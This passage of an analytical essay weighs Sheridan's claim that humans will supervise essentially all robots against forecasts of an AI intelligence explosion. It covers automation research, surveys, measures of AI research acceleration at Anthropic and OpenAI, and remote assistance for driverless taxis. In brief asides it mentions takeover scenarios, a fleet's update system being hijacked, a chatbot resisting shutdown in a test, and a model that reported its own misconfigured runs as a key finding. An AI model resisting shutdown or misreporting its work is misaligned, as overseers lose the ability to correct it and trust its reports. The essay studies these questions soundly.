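The panel's organiser, Christopher Brill, described two opposite approaches to automating cars. Tesla kept a human driver in reserve for safety. A team had crossed the United States in a Tesla with its driver-assistance system on for 96% of the time, at speeds of up to nearly 90 miles an hour. Google's latest experimental car had no steering wheel or pedals, because its supporters regarded the human as a dangerous source of unpredictability. Google's engineers had taken back control of earlier versions 341 times in 14 months, a fifth of those times because the software made poor decisions.

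### A forecast and a warning

De Winter and Hancock came closest to accepting both positions. Citing Sheridan's review, they wrote in 2021 that supervisory control would be the norm for the coming decades. They thought full automation was still rare outside tightly bounded systems such as dishwashers and telephone networks.

The same paper is much less reassuring at the end. De Winter and Hancock argued that people keep their remaining tasks only because nobody has yet built a robot that can do them, and that once engineers overcome such a barrier, "we do not go back". They expected their grandchildren to have to look up the words "truck driver" and "taxi driver". They also thought it arguable that some large social media businesses were already pursuing goals outside human control.

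The forecast and the warning are compatible if the forecast covers only the decades before the grandchildren grow up. On that reading, de Winter and Hancock accepted Sheridan's claim for those decades but expected it to become false later.

The claim that "we do not go back" after automating a job is too strong as a general rule. In 2018 Tesla replaced some of the robots on its Model 3 production line with people because the robots did the job badly, and Elon Musk admitted that the company had automated too much. The rule is more plausible where a machine is better and cheaper than the people it replaced.

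De Winter and Hancock's main argument is about how far people can adapt to machines. They estimated that training, strict procedures and careful staff selection can each improve performance about threefold. In one example, a volunteer practised pressing the right combination of ten keys for 75,000 trials. The average response time fell from 1.2 seconds to 0.4, but most of the gain came early and it stopped improving after about 40,000 trials.

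De Winter and Hancock mention the possibility that people would improve 27-fold if the gains from the three methods multiplied perfectly. A supervisor whose machine became a hundred times faster would still fall behind. The figures are rough and come mostly from manual work, whereas supervisors depend more on judgement than on speed. Still, the argument is a good reason to design machines that people can supervise instead of expecting supervisors to keep up.

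### Human factors and general AI

Most human factors research concerns particular machines, such as cars and aircraft, but Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) examined artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*. They thought AGI could either revolutionise humanity or destroy it.

Salmon and his colleagues used Prometheus, an imaginary system from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, as their test case. In Tegmark's opening story, a secretive team builds an AI that is very good at designing AI, uses it to get rich and eventually takes over the world. The researchers examined fifteen categories of human factors method and concluded that all of them could help in designing such a system, though some would need extending.

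This is a reasonable plan for research but weak evidence that people could control an AGI. Human factors researchers usually learn by watching operators use a machine, and in 2021 nobody had an AGI to operate. Methods that work for operator errors, such as a pilot misreading a dial, may not work when the machine can mislead its operator.

Two years later, Hancock went further in *Are Humans Still Necessary?* (2023). Sheridan expected people to keep the supervisor's job, but Hancock saw that job as a stage on the way to removing people from every control loop, and then perhaps from maintenance and even design. If machines took over the design of other machines, one of the conditions for Good's intelligence explosion would be met.

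Hancock may be right that human involvement is declining, but it does not have to end at zero. If one person supervises ten robots, then a hundred, then a thousand, the attention each robot gets falls by 90% at every step but never reaches zero. Because Sheridan set no minimum, his claim could stay literally true after supervisors had become too busy to notice a serious fault.

### A dispute within the field

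De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, argued that the field of human factors itself was losing credibility and that its research on automation had almost no effect on industry. For decades its researchers had warned that people make poor supervisors of automation, but companies had sold the automation anyway. Another group of researchers asked 18 scientists and practitioners in the field to rate its impact on the world from 1 to 10, and the average rating was 4.95.

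De Winter and Eisma also thought the warnings had proved largely wrong. They cited interviews in which Tesla drivers reported being more attentive and less tired with driver assistance, and an observational study in which drivers still responded well to difficult situations. They added that sales of such cars kept rising with no sign of a significant increase in fatal accidents.

If they are right, supervision works better than most of Sheridan's colleagues believed. But the accident evidence is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a system doubled the risk of death from one to two per 100 million miles. Over a billion miles it would cause ten extra deaths, which nobody would notice among the roughly 40,000 people who die on American roads each year. To detect the increase, researchers would have to compare the crash rates of similar drivers on similar roads, with and without the system.

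De Winter and Eisma's criticism of laboratory research also counts against their optimism. They complained that hundreds of simulator studies had tested cars that give drivers five to seven seconds to take over when asked, although hardly any such cars existed. In the cars people were driving, drivers might have about one second, often with no warning. The real task seems harder than the simulated one, so the studies may have underestimated the problem.

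The journal published ten replies in 2025. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, report that most commentators thought the field was healthy. Some pointed to its growth in China, Latin America and Africa, and several cited its influence on safety rules and standards. De Winter and Eisma answered that rules and membership figures measure activity, not impact. Guy Walker and Philip Greening thought the original criticism had not been bold enough, while Hancock and a co-author believed the field could survive if it strengthened its theory and had more practical effect.

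The dispute was about the future of a profession, and no one in it was trying to test the singularity thesis. But de Winter and Eisma ended by warning that their colleagues were being left behind by "recursively self-improving AI", as if the feedback loop Good described had already begun. They offered little evidence for this beyond the rapid progress of AI models. They also predicted that within five to ten years technology companies would launch cars that drive themselves and AI that could replace some office workers, designers and academics, although four years earlier de Winter had expected supervisory control to remain the norm for decades.

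De Winter and Eisma did include one small experiment on automating research. In 1949 the psychologist Walter Grether had measured how quickly and accurately 176 people could read nine designs of aircraft instrument. De Winter and Eisma showed pictures of the nine dials to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and had it score each dial from 0 to 100 on eight statements, repeating this 475 times. The average scores correlated strongly with Grether's error rates and reading times.

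A cheap model thus came close to reproducing the pattern of a classic experiment without any participants. De Winter and Eisma acknowledge that it may have learned the results from Grether's paper or later work, but they think critics often exaggerate this problem. A better test would have the model score new dials before anyone ran the experiment. Success would show that AI can speed up research on how people use machines, but not that it can improve AI.

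### What experts and the public expected

*The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006) reported an early survey on losing control of technology. Between November 2005 and April 2006, 742 people responded to seven scenarios for 2020. In one, software agents would remove people so completely from activities such as surveillance and security that technology "beyond our control" would create dangers nobody recognised until it was too late to reverse them. Of the respondents, 42% agreed with this scenario, 54% disagreed and 4% did not answer.

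The sample came from a list of early internet experts, who could invite colleagues, and from the members of several internet organisations. More than half of the respondents had been online before 1993. Because the sample was not random, the results show what a well-informed group thought, but they have no margin of error and cannot be applied to experts in general.

The scenario also combined several predictions, so someone who expected automated surveillance but thought people could undo it would have had to disagree. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* reports that many of the engineers and computer scientists who disagreed objected to the words "impossible to reverse". Few respondents brought up the singularity, and most thought it would come long after 2020, if at all.

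Their written answers are more useful than the percentages because they give reasons. Fred Baker, who chaired the Internet Society's board, wrote that no computer could be completely out of control until one found a way to stop people from unplugging it. Pekka Nikander of Ericsson thought no technical change was irreversible while people controlled the police and other armed forces, but added that reversing it might mean social and economic collapse. This is a large qualification, because few people would call a reversal with that risk a practical way to correct a fault.

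The writer Howard Rheingold pointed out that power grids were already too complex to control predictably at all times, which was why parts of them occasionally failed. His example supports the worry about complexity but not the one about irreversibility, because engineers get the power back on.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them to judge the argument for an intelligence explosion. According to this argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Slightly more than half of this group gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

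This is substantial support for part of the singularity thesis from people who know the technology, given before AI advanced faster than most forecasts had predicted. But the question began with "if", so it did not measure when they expected AI to do nearly all research. It also did not ask about control, so a researcher could expect progress to become ten times faster and still believe that every robot would have a human supervisor.

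Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked the Swedish public more directly about losing control. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 (25.4%) completed the survey. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and if so, when. The table gives the share who expected each one.

| Development | Expected it |
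|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| A major increase in unemployment | 40.9% |
| A major improvement in living standards | 40.3% |
| A major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| Computers or robots that can do every type of job as well as people | 28.4% |

In the last two rows, more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines to match people at every type of job. These answers could be consistent, because some jobs, such as plumbing and nursing, require a capable body, while a superintelligence could exist only as software. Some respondents may have had this difference in mind, but others may have found one question more alarming than the other.

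Some evidence supports the second explanation. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted the respondents into three groups by their pattern of answers. In a group making up 42% of the sample, about 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, and around 70% expected mass unemployment and damage to democracy. In the largest group, which was optimistic about AI, only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Many answers may therefore reflect a general feeling about AI more than a judgement about whether people could control a superintelligence.

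The wording also gave no option for superintelligence that people could control. Anyone who expected this had to answer no, as did people who expected no superintelligence at all. The 33.9% measures public worry, but the other two-thirds can't be read as confidence in human control.

### Three meanings of control

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "control", which can mean direction (setting a machine's goals), supervision (watching it and being able to step in) or correction (reliably stopping or changing it). People can direct a machine without being able to supervise or correct it.

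Suppose oceanographers send a robot submarine under an Antarctic ice shelf for 24 hours to map the sea floor. They choose the area and program the route, then lose contact with the submarine once it is under the ice. An hour later, a faulty sensor sends it the wrong way.

| Meaning of control | Do the oceanographers have it? |
|---|---|
| Direction | Yes, because they chose what the submarine is for and where it should go |
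| Supervision | No, because they cannot see the fault or send new instructions |
| Correction | No, because they cannot stop it during the remaining 23 hours |

Sheridan could correctly call the submarine a telerobot, since people check and reprogram it between dives, and Russell could also correctly call it a machine that nobody can switch off. It is fairly harmless only because it has a limited battery and nothing to gain by avoiding its owners.

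A person can also correct a robot without being able to direct it. For example, someone who finds a delivery robot blocking the pavement may be able to press its stop button, but cannot decide what it delivers or to whom.

It also matters who has control. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, told Pew Research Center that people always have control but often choose to give it up. Her example was an airline agent who says that "the computer won't allow it". The airline's programmers can change the rule, but the agent and the passenger can't. In Tegmark's story, the team that owns Prometheus gains control over everyone else. The claim that "humans" control a machine can therefore be true even when almost no one has a say.

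Sheridan's sentence is mostly about people directing robots and occasionally supervising them, while the warnings from Vinge, Russell and Christiano are mostly about whether people can correct machines. Evidence that robots still have supervisors supports Sheridan but does not show that the warnings are wrong, and a chatbot that resists shutdown in a test does not refute Sheridan.

### When the claims contradict each other

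The two claims conflict only if they concern the same date, the same machines and the same meaning of control. Neither has a fixed date and only Sheridan's is limited to robots, so both could be true.

The two positions would conflict if one side predicted that in 2035 people will be able to reliably stop or change almost any robot, and the other predicted that by then AI will have made this impossible for most robots. At most one of these predictions could be true, and an observer in 2035 could find out which. Neither Sheridan nor Good made a prediction this exact, so only these sharpened versions of what they wrote contradict each other.

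Sheridan's "essentially all" allows for a few uncontrolled machines, but a few exceptions could quickly become many. A company may run 100,000 robots on the same software and send them all updates through the internet. Anyone or anything that took over the update system could take all 100,000 supervised robots out of human control on the same day.

Three questions of fact remain once the terms are clear:

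1. **Does AI speed up its own progress?** If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, people may have much less time than Sheridan's "foreseeable future" suggests. If progress still depends on slow experiments and human researchers, they have longer to prepare.
2. **How much do robots still need people?** A robot that stops whenever it meets something unusual keeps its supervisor employed. If robots can handle nearly all of those cases, owners will have a strong financial reason to remove the supervisor.
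3. **Does human supervision work?** A supervisor has to notice a fault, understand it and act before it does serious harm. If people often fail at any of these, a robot can have a supervisor and still be out of control when it matters.

The answers could support different positions. For example, robots might need very little help while their supervisors could still stop them immediately. The third question matters even if AI stops improving, because people already rely on supervisors to keep cars, aircraft and factory robots safe.

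## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI could do most AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Good's feedback loop requires AI to do research that once needed people, models to improve faster as a result, and each round of improvement to add more research ability than the next round requires. Agents that write ten times as much code do not speed up research if the code has to wait to run on the same number of chips. Progress could also double its pace once, when agents take over from people, and then slow down as the easy discoveries run out.

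By December 2026 there was strong evidence that AI did a large share of the work at leading laboratories, and fairly good evidence that this had sped up progress at one of them, Anthropic. Nobody had published enough to show whether the gains would stay ahead of the rising difficulty of making further progress.

### How strong the loop has to be

Researchers who model the feedback loop in AI development use a number called r to weigh improvements in software against the increasing difficulty of research problems. It is the number of times software capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software capability means what a laboratory can get out of a fixed set of chips.

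Suppose AI does all the research, so each doubling of capability doubles the pace of research. Each doubling also needs more research than the last. If r is 0.7, the next doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research, so it takes 35% longer. If r is 1.4, it needs 1.64 times as much and takes 18% less time.

This fits the growth model from earlier, dI/dt = k × I^p. If total research effort is R, capability I is proportional to R^r, so each extra unit of research raises I by an amount proportional to I^(1 − 1/r). The AI supplies research at a rate proportional to I. Multiplying the two gives growth proportional to I^(2 − 1/r), so:

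p = 2 − 1/r

An r above 1 therefore makes p greater than 1, and growth accelerates. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 1.29 | 18% shorter | 2.4 years |

With r at 1.4, the formula reaches infinity after 2.8 years.

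A common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). If a laboratory's algorithms double in efficiency 1.4 times a year while its research inputs double once, r is 1.4. Both growth rates are hard to measure, even from inside the laboratory.

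### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin (机器之心, 2026) summarised the internal data behind the announcement. Until June, AI agents in OpenAI's research division ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used about $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top 10% of users used more than $7,000 worth.

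The number of hours agents run is a poor measure of research, because an agent that runs all night and achieves nothing still adds to the total. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as such measures. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This fits Sheridan's idea of supervisory control, applied to research.

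The company gave success rates in a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without any help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). At a 46% success rate, agents would save a lot of labour on a ten-task project, but a researcher would still have to step in on five or six of the tasks.

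Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

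The missing 35% included some of the most important parts of research. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A system that makes this mistake in a feedback loop could devote its next round of research to a false result.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious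 weakness in a system meant to judge its own improvements.

If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points within weeks. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and it now partly automates that step. The results count against the idea that AI can already run research by itself, but a model that falls short of Epoch's demanding standard may still make a researcher much faster.

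### The length of task a model can finish

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates it by giving models a large set of mostly software tasks and timing people on the same tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

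A shrinking doubling time is stronger evidence of a feedback loop than a steady one, since ordinary exponential growth also has a steady doubling time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the rate from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, so the doubling time has since fallen by almost half. But AI companies also spent far more money during this period and trained their models intensively on coding, so the change need not have come from AI doing research.

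In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, therefore required little improvement in ability. Today's models are well past that range, so this effect cannot explain their recent progress.

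*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, though, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

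A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from METR's work, he estimated that the best models in September should complete 27-hour tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's estimate for its own work was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9 minutes, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. Comparing the same models on both measures reduced the gaps to 33 and 41 times.

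Much of the gap comes from requiring 80% success. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their horizon at 50% success is probably very roughly three hours. The success rate falls only from 80% to about 50% as tasks get some fifteen times longer. This suggests that many failures have little to do with length and more to do with unclear instructions or missing context. Some tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. His figures are good evidence that a model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do any given day of a researcher's work, but weaker evidence that progress has been slow.

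METR found a similar gap when it added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth. A computer can check answers in programming and mathematics, which makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct ones, but it cannot quickly check whether a research direction is a good choice.

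Even specialists have found the time horizon hard to predict. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she called her forecasts for software much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original prediction, although the harder tasks make the comparison inexact.

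### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's outside investigation of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

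The investigators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If the 1.9 and 80% figures are both right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

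The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable choices of analysis, and is 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but only Anthropic and METR have worked with the underlying data.

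METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust. There is some reason to trust METR, because it is an outside evaluator and, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

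Pretraining loss provides one partial check that does not depend on tests of particular skills. It measures how well a model predicts ordinary text before companies train it to write code or solve problems. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, after OpenAI had published its own. Loss has fallen over time at both companies. If it fell steadily faster, that would suggest that the acceleration goes beyond the skills they train for directly.

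A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI is speeding up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to more than double their pace for overall progress to double. If each had supplied half the growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, the figure would be 2.5.
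2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, research labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, which gives four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary boost keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is tenfold.

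She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the staff cannot observe how long the same work would have taken without AI. The argument also depends heavily on its assumptions. If algorithms supplied nearly all the earlier growth, the first figure drops to about two and the second to about four.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's investigation or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already met it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is very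 uncertain, and r is meant to measure this.

### Would computing power run short?

AI can write code far faster than companies can build chip factories, so the fastest version of Good's loop would be a software-only explosion, in which AI keeps finding better algorithms for much the same chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this is plausible, because past progress in algorithms suggests the feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

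The main objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace it, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their first model implied that labour can replace computing power easily, but their second, which took into account that experiments have to grow along with the best AI models, implied that it hardly can at all.

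If AI gave a laboratory a thousand times more research labour but no more chips, the speedup would depend on how well labour can replace chips. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, as Cotra assumes, research would speed up about 32 times, the square root of a thousand. If each researcher can do nothing without a fixed number of chips, research would not speed up at all.

An explosion also requires a higher r if research effort rises only with the square root of capability. In that case, p becomes 1.5 − 1/r, so r has to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. An r of 1.4, which is enough for an explosion in the table above, would give a p of only 0.79.

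Better software can overcome this if it also lets experiments use less computation. An algorithm that needs half the computation lets the same chips run twice as many experiments. If that holds for every useful experiment, the condition is once again that r is above 1. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best models, more efficient algorithms do not free many chips. Whitfill and Wu's two results largely reflect these two possibilities, and with data from only four companies they could not determine which is right.

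Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were better than any earlier model, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise thought that more efficient use of compute was a very large part of the acceleration. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are compatible because a laboratory can use many chips in experiments to find an algorithm that needs few chips for training.

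People who expect an explosion also think that chips affect its timing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies limit research on more capable models to 15% of their computing power from January 2027. In their example, a company currently uses 64%, so the limit would cut the computing power for this research by more than three-quarters. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. This implies that a severe shortage of chips would slow the process without stopping it, but Larsen and Dean assume that an explosion is coming, so their estimate is not evidence for one.

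### Measuring r

Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones, which makes r hard to estimate. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. Companies have been enlarging their training runs every year, so some of the gains they credit to algorithms come from the extra chips. A software-only explosion would add few chips, so the gains from algorithms would be smaller.

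Davidson thinks the effect is minor, because companies probably compare each model with a recent one. He imagines a company that trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with three times as many in 2026. The older algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

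The correction matters more if r is close to 1. A 3.3-fold gain is 1.74 doublings and a 2.5-fold gain is 1.32, so r drops by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.4 would become 1.07, and an estimate of 1.2 would become 0.91, which is too low for an explosion. But even at 0.91, the thousandfold gain in the table would take only about seven years, so such systems would not be much easier to control than if r were slightly above 1.

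METR's finding at Anthropic is compatible with r above or below 1, because handing research to AI for the first time sharply raises research effort whatever r is. Suppose AI multiplies a laboratory's research effort by ten and the boost then stops growing. If r is 0.7, the software would end up about five times as capable as it would otherwise have been, and progress would gradually return to its old pace. If the boost instead keeps growing with capability and r is 1.4, progress would keep accelerating. The first year could look much the same in both cases.

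Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. A useful test would be whether progress speeds up again in 2027 at a laboratory that is not adding chips or staff faster than before. Outsiders could check this only if the laboratory published its research inputs along with its test scores. They would also need the comparison Davidson recommends, in which a company trains its newest algorithms with the previous year's computing power.

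## How much human control do robots still need?

Ten years after Sheridan's forecast, people still decide what almost every robot is for, but many robots now work for hours without anyone watching them. A surgical robot moves only when a surgeon moves its controls, whereas a driverless taxi can cross a city unwatched. Sheridan's forecast covers both, so a better way to test it is to measure how much of a person's time each robot takes.

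### How many robots one person can run

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot goes on working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction effort is roughly how long the person then takes to help it. The formula is:

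fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction effort) + 1

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate, is the time a robot works alone divided by the time it then needs help, plus one for the robot being helped. If a warehouse robot works alone for 55 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help, eleven others can work while the operator helps it, so the fan-out is 12. A robot that works alone for 8 hours and then needs 30 seconds of help has a fan-out of 961. Both robots depend on a person, but the first takes up about 8% of that person's time and the second about 0.1%.

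Designers can raise fan-out by making human help quicker or robots more independent. In the first example, cutting each intervention to 2.5 minutes or doubling the time alone to 110 minutes gives a fan-out of 23. Olsen and Goodrich called robots that need no intervention "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal" and wanted robots that make good use of human attention.

They also described several ways these measures can mislead. A slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so its operator can leave it alone for longer even though it is no more capable. An operator with many robots has to remember what each one was doing, so helping each one takes more effort as the number grows. Engineers who keep reprogramming a robot also interact with it, but a fan-out based only on the operator's time leaves out their work.

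The number of robots one person can handle, called fan-out, also depends on the operator's judgement. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguished the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator thinks it can. If a robot could run for an hour but a nervous operator spends five minutes checking it after every ten minutes, the fan-out is 3 instead of 13. Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

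Fan-out is also an average, so it doesn't show what happens when many robots need help at once. If all 961 robots in the second example stopped together, the last one would wait eight hours. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had a milder version of this problem in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many of them sent requests for confirmation at about the same time. Waymo acknowledged that the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

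### Driverless taxis

Waymo's passengers choose the destination, the company chooses where its cars operate, and state regulators can restrict that choice. Nobody watches a particular car continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote agents respond to specific requests from the driving software, which uses or rejects their advice.

Waymo's arrangement reverses level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer suggests an action and the person decides. The scale has no level for this arrangement because Sheridan and Verplank assumed that advice would go from the machine to the person.

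A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a human agent in the United States, and about 250 if the agent is abroad. Those delays could be dangerous if the agent were steering remotely, but they matter much less if the car does its own steering and braking. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed the same division of labour in 1967 for machines on the Moon.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents were in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. This ratio doesn't measure fan-out, the number of cars one agent can handle at once, because some cars are parked or charging and agents spend part of their shifts waiting for requests.

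Waymo's mileage gives a better idea of how much help the cars need. They were driving about four million miles a week, which would take 200,000 hours at an average of 20 miles an hour. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, so each hour of driving could have had at most about three and a half minutes of an agent's time on average. The true figure must be lower, because the agents were not always busy. This estimate relies on the company's numbers and an assumed speed, and it leaves out mechanics, cleaners and engineers.

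Nobody outside the industry can replace this estimate with a measurement. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo did tell him that its rate of requests per mile had fallen and that its software resolves most requests before an agent answers. Both claims are plausible, but Waymo withheld the figures needed to check them.

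The companies also give their remote staff different powers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, does not let its staff steer or brake. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). In a letter that Markey's office published with Aurora's, Tesla said its staff can drive a robotaxi at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo had a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February had used it only in training.

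No one in an office at any of these companies could steer a vehicle travelling at normal speed. A Waymo passenger can press a button that makes the car pull over, which is an example of Yampolskiy's "implicit control". The passenger is therefore often better able to stop the car than the staff who assist it.

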